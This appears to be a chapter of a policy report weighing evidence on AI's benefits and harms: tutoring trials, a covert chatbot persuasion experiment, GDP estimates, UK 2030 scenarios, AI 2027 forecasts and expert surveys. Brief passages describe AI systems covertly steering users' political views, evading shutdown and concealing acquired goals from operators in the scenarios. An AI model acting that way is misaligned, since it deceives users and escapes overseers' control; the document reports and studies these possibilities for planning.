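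These results are hard to interpret because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, as the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) pointed out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the assistant harmed only its users, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would drop a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, which is not believable when many users opened the assistant only once.

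Access to the assistant may have affected the courses in other ways, such as by making students feel freer to use other chatbots for their homework. Stricter markers may also have been assigned the assistant by chance, since 30 instructors is a small number to randomise. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, but it also gives the university no reason to expect a benefit. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university has held off on a wider release.

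| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Role of the AI | Part of lessons planned by teachers | One click away during remedial practice | Optional help on the course website |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Typical student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at least once |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial teaching | Same or similar courses without it |
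| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in the same course, −0.29 overall |

### Why the tutors' results differed

The clearest difference is who decided when to use the AI. In Sierra Leone the teacher decided, whereas students in Tennessee and Maryland had to ask for help, and most didn't. The tutors also behaved differently. Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. At Maryland, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the semester, and 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions.

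Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built and refined their own AI tools for 55 science and technology classes with 7,200 students. The students' performance improved on assessments they took without AI.

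Getting students to use a program more is not always enough, though. On an American literacy platform, encouragement from human tutors raised children's usage but not their achievement. The three trials also differed in country, age group, subject and AI model. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, so the same lessons might add less in a school with plenty. Three results are too few to separate all these explanations.

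### Open and covert persuasion

Lists of harms often include manipulation, and experiments leave little doubt that chatbots can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, from laypeople to experts, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than even the experts.

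To estimate the danger to an election, an assessor also needs to know how often persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

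Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect may be zero. A broader measure of three questions showed a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations. But people answered immediately after that conversation, and some of the effect may fade. In a side experiment about social media, the shift in attitudes fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks.

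Covert persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. To estimate the effect on those the argument reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had at least one such conversation:

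0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity cannot fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. A company could argue more forcefully, but people noticed even these restrained arguments. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

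A determined company might shift opinions more than the researchers did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. It might also shift them less on subjects where people have firmer opinions than many Americans have on basic income. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election.

An assessment should include both numbers. If one user in 20 had an open conversation and shifted by 21 points, the average shift across all users would be about 1 point, the same as in the covert campaign. An assessor who applied the 21-point figure to the whole electorate would exaggerate the harm about twentyfold.

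### Growth from building and growth from use

Almost every list of AI's potential benefits includes economic growth. AI can raise national income in two different ways, because companies spend money building data centres and people may then produce more by using AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), by the economist Jason Furman, estimated the first effect. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate a baseline in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

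By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. The buildout had therefore raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. An assessment that counted everyone's income would also include the earnings of the foreign factories that made the equipment, so the estimated benefit depends on whose income is counted.

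A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever finds a good use for the computers inside, so none of that 0.6% is evidence that AI is useful. The gain could also reverse. In the same model, if the boom ended and the stock market gains were lost, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. In *What If?*, which presents the simulations, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and that other models would produce different results.

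People who list "economic growth" usually mean the second effect, higher productivity. Furman left it out of the estimate and called the signs of it so far "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged the effect on national productivity to be small so far, and noted that most firms were using AI little or not at all. The small effect to date is therefore a poor guide to what wider use or more capable systems would bring, which economists try to predict in their growth forecasts.

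### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect harms after they have happened, including ones that researchers did not think to test for in trials. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, mostly news articles, about events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. It groups reports of the same event. The OECD runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically.

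These records are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, since one well-documented case, such as a person losing money to a cloned voice, is enough to show it. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because the number of recorded cases depends on what people notice and what journalists choose to report. Journalists may stop covering wrongful arrests caused by face recognition once they are no longer new. Victims may never learn that AI played a part, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about their failures.

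The number of AI incidents recorded in a database can rise even when fewer occur. In a hypothetical example, AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents in one year, and a database records 2% of them. The next year there are 800 incidents, but the database records 5% because journalists have become more interested. The count doubles from 20 to 40 although the number of incidents has fallen by a fifth. Even a complete count would have to be compared with the number of uses, because 40 failures would be alarming in a thousand uses but very few in a billion.

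Databases also miss harms that only a comparison can reveal. If the assistant at Maryland did lower grades, no student could have known that their grade would have been higher without it. A voter whose opinion shifts slightly after weeks of covert argument has no incident to report. Because the databases do not record benefits, a growing list of incidents cannot show that AI does more harm than good.

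### Adding conditions to an entry

A group filling in an ABCD table could use this evidence to replace "personalised learning" with two entries. Under benefits, it might write "maths lessons that teachers plan around an AI tutor, compared with usual lessons", and under disadvantages, "chatbots that give students the answers, compared with practising alone". The estimated gain for the first is 0.26 standard deviations in one country. The two entries don't contradict each other, and a school can see which one describes its own plans.

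Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Most people would count that as a benefit, although it relies on the same ability as political manipulation. An entry on persuasion should therefore state who controls the chatbot, what it argues for and whether users know its purpose.

Conditions take time to write and can make a table too long to read, so a group can include only those that would change its decision. A school choosing an AI tutor needs to know whether it gives away answers, but may not need to know which company built its servers.

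### Harms that trials cannot measure

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a trial of 3,000 people records no cases of a severe harm, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its frequency at about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would probably not appear in the trial, yet it would affect 1,000 people if 100 million people used the product.

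Trials can't measure the effects of a catastrophe that affects everyone, because there would be no control group and the experiment would be unethical. They also miss effects that appear only when everyone has the technology. An AI tutor might raise one student's chance of a university place, but giving every applicant a tutor would not increase the number of places.

Trials can measure only existing AI systems, and these also change faster than researchers can publish. Google updated Gemini during the eight-week study in Sierra Leone, and after the Tennessee trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start conversations itself.

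Results from current systems can help assessors judge future ones if they identify what limited the effect. In Tennessee, the main limit was students' reluctance to ask for help, so a tutor that was better at mathematics would not necessarily teach them more, but one that detected their mistakes and offered help unprompted might. Covert persuasion depended on opportunities in ordinary conversation, which would become more common if people consulted AI about most of their decisions. Neither argument helps much in assessing the risk of losing human control over AI, because that risk depends on abilities that the systems in these trials did not have.

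## Scenario exercises

Governments plan for AI systems that nobody has built yet by describing several possible futures, or scenarios, and asking how a policy would fare in each. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030. It prepared the first quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and released the second in June 2026.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

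More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the first set of scenarios, according to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The project team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning very important factors whose course is unknown. The five were AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and how much countries cooperate.

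The team then described two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties. Under access, for example, either big technology companies control most systems, or start-ups and open-source developers run many of their own. The outcomes can be combined in 32 ways, which is far too many to write up.

To shorten the list, the team used morphological analysis, which identifies values of several variables that could plausibly occur together. They checked each outcome against every outcome of the other four uncertainties, making 40 comparisons. A single impossible pair rules out eight combinations, because the three remaining uncertainties have two outcomes each. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting.

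The 2026 update treats adoption and labour displacement as separate uncertainties, but as a pair they fail the test, because AI could hardly put large numbers of people out of work if few organisations adopted it.

| | Little displacement | Much displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low adoption** | Keep: few firms use AI, so few jobs go | Strike out: firms cannot replace staff with AI they do not use |
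| **High adoption** | Keep: AI helps staff to do more | Keep: AI replaces staff |

With six uncertainties and two outcomes each, there would be 64 combinations, and striking out this pair would remove 16 of them.

This judgement is less firm than the table suggests. The Government Office for Science accepts that uneven adoption could still displace many workers, for example if a few very large employers automated their offices. Its view of this pair has also changed. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a scenario in the first set, had an adoption score of 3 out of 5. The office raised the score to 5 for the scenario's successor because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The results of a consistency test therefore depend on what the experts believed about cause and effect at the time.

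Because the experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, the number that contain a harm does not measure its probability. Unemployment reaches recession levels or worse in two of the five 2026 scenarios, but that does not mean the chance of this is 40%. In 2023, GO-Science left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require new policy. The mix of good and bad futures in that set therefore reflects this decision.

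### The five scenarios for 2030

The 2026 update places each scenario on a scale from 1 to 5 for six critical uncertainties.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
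| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each scale runs between the extremes the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. High scores are not always good. A 5 for security means AI mostly does what its operators intend, while a 5 for displacement means it replaces large numbers of workers. The scores for Transformation Economy and Take-Off both add up to 18, although AI systems generally obey their operators in the first scenario and secretly resist them in the second.

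In the **Slow Burn** scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limited computing power, a shortage of specialised data and the limits of current model designs. AI writes nearly all code and contributes to drug discovery, but legal, social and safety concerns keep organisations from giving it much freedom, so the economy gains little. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. Even in this mild future, hostile states send AI agents to persuade voters, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship or therapy.

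Progress is just as slow in **Open Frontier**, but open models have come much closer to closed ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, which raises productivity considerably and makes countries less dependent on American companies. Criminals and hostile states adapt them too, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

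In the **Augmented Growth** scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Law, custom and scarce computing power keep people involved in most of the work, and most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff drastically. Unemployment stays stable, real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s, and many patients get better care, but many workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails.

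In **Transformation Economy**, AI is equally capable, but firms use it mainly to replace people. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Patients still get better treatment. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves Britain. A fall in consumer spending cancels out almost all the growth economists might have expected.

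In **Take-Off**, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, largely because it has automated AI research. Decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years, and economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom. But unemployment is above recession levels, and a minority of asset owners collects a growing share of the gains. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. The leading AI now controls critical systems and conceals goals it acquired accidentally in training. The office warns that, in the most extreme case, this could become an existential threat.

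The first four scenarios form two pairs with equal capability, but all five other scores differ within each pair. Open models may help explain why Open Frontier is more dangerous than Slow Burn, but Open Frontier also has less cooperation, and its businesses give AI more freedom, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of open models.

Some differences between the scenarios come from assumptions about the economy rather than about AI. Mass unemployment nearly wipes out growth in Transformation Economy because people without jobs spend less. Job displacement is even higher in Take-Off, yet growth is rapid because spending by the rich and an investment boom make up for the lost demand. The Government Office for Science sets out these assumptions in an annex. The two scenarios therefore differ on whether the economy could grow while millions lose their jobs, and a reader would need an economic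 model to choose between them.

### What holds across the scenarios

According to the office, several findings recur in most or all of the five futures:

- AI becomes more capable, even if progress slows.
- It could bring large benefits, and it could cause serious harm even without a dramatic improvement in its abilities.
- Office work changes even where few people lose their jobs, because AI takes over more of the routine tasks.
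- Adoption spreads unevenly, so some firms and countries pull ahead.
- A few companies continue to dominate the most advanced AI.
- Countries go on competing, led by the United States and China.

The finding about dominant companies is the weakest, because many companies and countries compete at the frontier in the Open Frontier scenario. The scenarios' agreement about capability is not evidence for that finding, because the office's scale allows no future in which AI stops improving, so the scenarios could not have disagreed.

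Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, did include such a future. They interviewed nine experts and described four paths:

| Path | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days |
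| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental tasks |

Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four paths. Their evidence ended in October 2025, and models have improved since, so progress can no longer stop at the October 2025 level, though it could still stop at a higher one. The paths describe AI's abilities, such as language, creativity and robotics, so an assessor would have to add the benefits and harms.

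### Without British policy or probabilities

Every UK scenario leaves out new government policy, although GO-Science said in the first set that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. The right policy might make the harms smaller and the benefits larger than the scenarios describe.

It is hard to keep policy out of the scenarios entirely, because other governments act in them. In Take-Off, for instance, the United States forms a partnership with its leading AI companies. In Augmented Growth, the safest of the five futures, shared safety standards have been agreed by allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Britain has apparently already joined the agreement, so officials would struggle to use that scenario to test whether it should.

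The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues give none for theirs either, and their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Without likelihoods, the scenarios are almost impossible to prove wrong. The office says the real future will combine elements of all five of its scenarios, so nearly any outcome in 2030 would fit.

### AI 2027

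Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *AI 2027*. They told one detailed story, with dates and figures, and aimed for predictive accuracy. In the story, AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far surpassing people, by the end of that year. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show how events could turn out better from roughly the same starting point.

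The two endings have a different purpose from the five UK scenarios. Both branch from a single account of very rapid AI progress and show how people might respond to it. They don't help readers decide what to do if progress is slow.

The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. When the story came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates, which they thought were as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 is more likely than any other single year and still think that arrival after 2027 is more likely than not.

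Their forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. By the start of 2026, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, brought his median forward to mid-2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI researcher better than any human team to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

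The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%. A government that had based its plans on their August forecast would have had to revise them by late December.

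### How the early predictions fared

The scenario is specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
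| AI assistants that use a computer struggle to become popular | Correct |

They concluded in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged the section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate because it described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which did not seem to have happened.

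This is a respectable record, and few forecasters publish their misses so openly. But the authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged the grades. In February, weighting each prediction equally would have produced 75% instead of 65%. The measures can also conflict. In August, AI's contribution to software research was among the measures furthest behind the story, yet the November estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress was ahead of the story.

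The predictions tested so far are also the easier ones. Revenue and test scores tend to follow trends, and a forecaster can do well by extending them. The benefits and harms that make the scenario important come later and depend on how AI systems and governments behave in circumstances that have never arisen, so a nearly correct prediction of OpenAI's revenue is weak evidence that the scenario is right about them.

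### The case against vivid stories

Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, acknowledged in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it valuable to work through specific possibilities even when a particular one is unlikely.

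Vividness can also affect how readers weigh benefits against harms. GO-Science reported that when researchers showed members of the public the first UK scenarios, participants found the risks easier to imagine and the main opportunities harder to grasp and value. The study was small and quick, and people may have had good reasons to put safety first. Still, a rogue system seizing a power grid is more vivid than a slightly higher rate of economic growth, and readers may give it more weight for that reason alone.

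Scenarios without probabilities give readers no way to correct for this. Two officials can accept everything in the Take-Off scenario and still want different policies if one gives it a 30% chance and the other 1%. Readers may also assign their own probabilities without meaning to. Someone who gives all five scenarios equal attention is in effect giving each a 20% chance.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption. The department argued that its strategic question was how Britain would use such AI, not whether it would exist. As a result, it did not test its plans against Slow Burn, in which an expensive investment in AI might be wasted.

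### Choosing a policy that does tolerably well

Defenders of scenarios reply that probabilities are the wrong tool for this problem. The Government Office for Science describes AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve that uncertainty. Planners who cannot predict which future will arrive can still look for a policy that would work tolerably well in all of them.

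In an exercise the office calls stress-testing, officials work out how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now to make it more resilient. They can also test the policy against sudden shocks, such as the failure of safety checks that governments and leading developers had agreed on. In a separate exercise called backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

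Suppose a government is introducing AI into its public offices. A fast rollout replaces most of the staff within a year. A staged rollout introduces AI gradually and keeps enough trained people to take over if something goes wrong. The table gives invented net benefits, in billions of pounds, compared with keeping the present arrangements.

| Scenario | Fast rollout | Staged rollout | Better policy and its lead |
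|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | −2 | +2 | Staged by 4 |
| Open Frontier | −3 | +1 | Staged by 4 |
| Augmented Growth | +10 | +6 | Fast by 4 |
| Transformation Economy | +9 | +5 | Fast by 4 |
| Take-Off | −12 | −2 | Staged by 10 |

The fast rollout has the best single result but could lose £12 billion, while the staged one loses £2 billion at worst. A government will choose the staged rollout whether it wants to limit its worst loss or its largest regret. Regret is the difference between the result of the policy it chose and the best result it could have had, given what happened. The largest regret is £10 billion for the fast rollout and £4 billion for the staged one.

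In its first set of scenarios, GO-Science named three "low regret" measures: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and strengthening international cooperation. These are sensible but easy to agree on. It presented harder questions, such as whether to allow powerful open models, as trade-offs, because the answer depends on which scenario occurs.

A government can also change course. The staged rollout is attractive partly because officials can speed it up if they see signs of Augmented Growth, such as reliable systems and stable employment. Under the 2026 guidance, they should decide in advance what to measure to tell which future is approaching. This works for problems that develop slowly enough to notice, but less well for Take-Off, where the leading AI system hides the warning signs.

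Another weakness of the reply is that the result depends on which scenarios are in the set. Suppose a sixth scenario were added, in which a pandemic keeps most human staff at home, at a cost of £16 billion under the staged rollout and £5 billion under the fast one. The staged rollout would then have both the larger possible loss (£16 billion against £12 billion) and the larger possible regret (£11 billion against £10 billion), so the fast one would be the better choice under both rules. Nobody has estimated how likely such a pandemic is. If the planners object that it is too improbable to include, they are relying on a probability after all.

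For some decisions, a rough probability is enough. If the three scenarios that favour the staged rollout are equally likely, it leads by an average of £6 billion in them, while the fast rollout leads by £4 billion in the other two. The fast rollout is then better on average only if the combined chance of Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is above 60%. Officials who are confident that it is well below 60% don't need a more precise estimate. Those who are unsure need help from forecasters, who can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe if AI becomes as capable as it does in Take-Off.

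## Expert surveys and forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) supplies many of the probabilities that scenario exercises leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey its members monthly for three years.

Many earlier surveys of AI experts took place only once. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports their median estimate that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. The researchers gave much later dates when asked about all occupations, although an occupation consists of tasks. AI has changed so much since then that the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

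### How the panel works

The LEAP panel's experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has its own themes, but the institute repeats some questions to see whether people have changed their minds. It also asks members to explain their answers.

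The institute usually reports the median, the middle forecast when all are ranked, so "the median expert" is a different person on different questions. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The median is 1%, but the average is about 10%. Using the median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result, but the median would stay at 1% even if the most worried expert moved from 40% to 90%. An assessor who multiplies the median probability by the size of the disaster may therefore get a much lower figure than one who uses the average.

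Medians can also make the experts look more certain than they are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the first forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts all agreed.

Many of the questions ask what will happen if AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but laws or cautious employers could still delay its use.

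### Large effects, good or bad

In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. The table uses figures from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Share who expect that... | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a somewhat or very positive effect overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
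| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them must expect AI to be good for the country and bad for relationships, because 57.5% and 68.4% add up to about 126%. These experts presumably think other benefits outweigh the harm to relationships, but the percentages don't show which benefits or by how much.

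The percentages also do not measure how large the overall effect would be. An expert who thinks AI will probably make life a little better, but gives it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, could reasonably answer "somewhat positive", and so could an expert who sees no chance of catastrophe. The 57.5% counts opinions about the direction of the effect, so an assessor cannot use it as a 57.5% probability that AI will do more good than harm.

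The institute measures AI's impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch). On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10.

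Like an earthquake scale, the levels measure the size of an effect, whether it is good or bad. AI that cured most diseases and AI that destroyed most cities could both reach Level 10. People who are very hopeful about AI and people who are very afraid of it may therefore give the same answer, while those who expect it to have little effect give a lower one.

Among people who had also taken part in Wave 1 nine months earlier, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These averages treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, which is doubtful on an ordinal scale. The share of these experts who considered Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which is a clearer sign of change.

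The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional (at the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050. The chance of it happening by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, although a reader who saw only the date might assume 50%.

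By the same calculation, the chance by 2039 is about 20%. *AI 2027* gives a far higher estimate, a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The definitions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap that large.

### Catastrophes, smaller disasters and crime

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The table gives the experts' median probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

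| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | About 12 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. The ratio is largest for 2030 because the experts consider a catastrophe by then extremely unlikely if progress is slow. The difference in percentage points grows with time, and it matters more than the ratio to an assessor estimating how many lives are at risk.

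These forecasts are conditional, so they compare worlds that may differ in many ways, while a causal forecast changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Speeding up AI would therefore not necessarily raise the risk by these amounts, as Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). For example, a military rivalry between the United States and China could speed up AI research and also lead both armies to trust AI with more weapons. The rivalry would then explain some of the extra risk in the rapid scenario, and slowing research without ending the rivalry would remove only part of that extra risk.

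If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. The implied risk from other causes is about 5% in both scenarios, which suggests that the panel does not expect advanced AI to prevent many pandemics or nuclear wars. The 5% estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

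The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens by then, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by that date for experts. Experts most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

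A single plane crash could meet the threshold for deaths. The catastrophe in the table would kill at least 16 million times as many people as that threshold requires. A newspaper that reported a 62% chance of a "major AI disaster" would be using the institute's definition correctly, but many readers would imagine something far worse.

Crime is easier to forecast because it is recorded every year. In 2025, people reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Forecast losses more than double even in the slow scenario, and only the additional $24 billion is associated with faster progress. Comparing $70 billion with today's figure would therefore overstate AI's contribution, as would using today's missed cancers as the baseline for an AI that reads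 scans.

The panel also considered political harm. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classified as authoritarian by 2040.

### Longer lives without greater satisfaction

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the survey of harms with one about benefits, Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results.

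The clearest benefit is in health. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. For 2050, the median expert forecasts 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panel members doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these diseases deadly. Some thought AI might help by reducing poverty, in which case the fall in deaths would depend partly on how widely AI's economic gains are shared.

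The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. The forecast of 95 is compatible with a 10% chance of AI catastrophe because a median describes a middle outcome, and a catastrophe is unlikely enough to leave that outcome largely unchanged. An assessor therefore has to include both the life expectancy forecast and the catastrophe forecast, since the first may not account for the second.

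Economic gains are less evenly spread. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median forecast for developing economies is nearly 6%, roughly their rate in the 2000s. Some members argued that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of the jobs that once helped them develop.

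The panel also predicted how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. A few heavy users who would demand very large sums pull up the average. The measure also counts dependence as a benefit. A worker who would lose her job without a chatbot might demand thousands of dollars to give it up, even if she had been just as happy before her employer required it.

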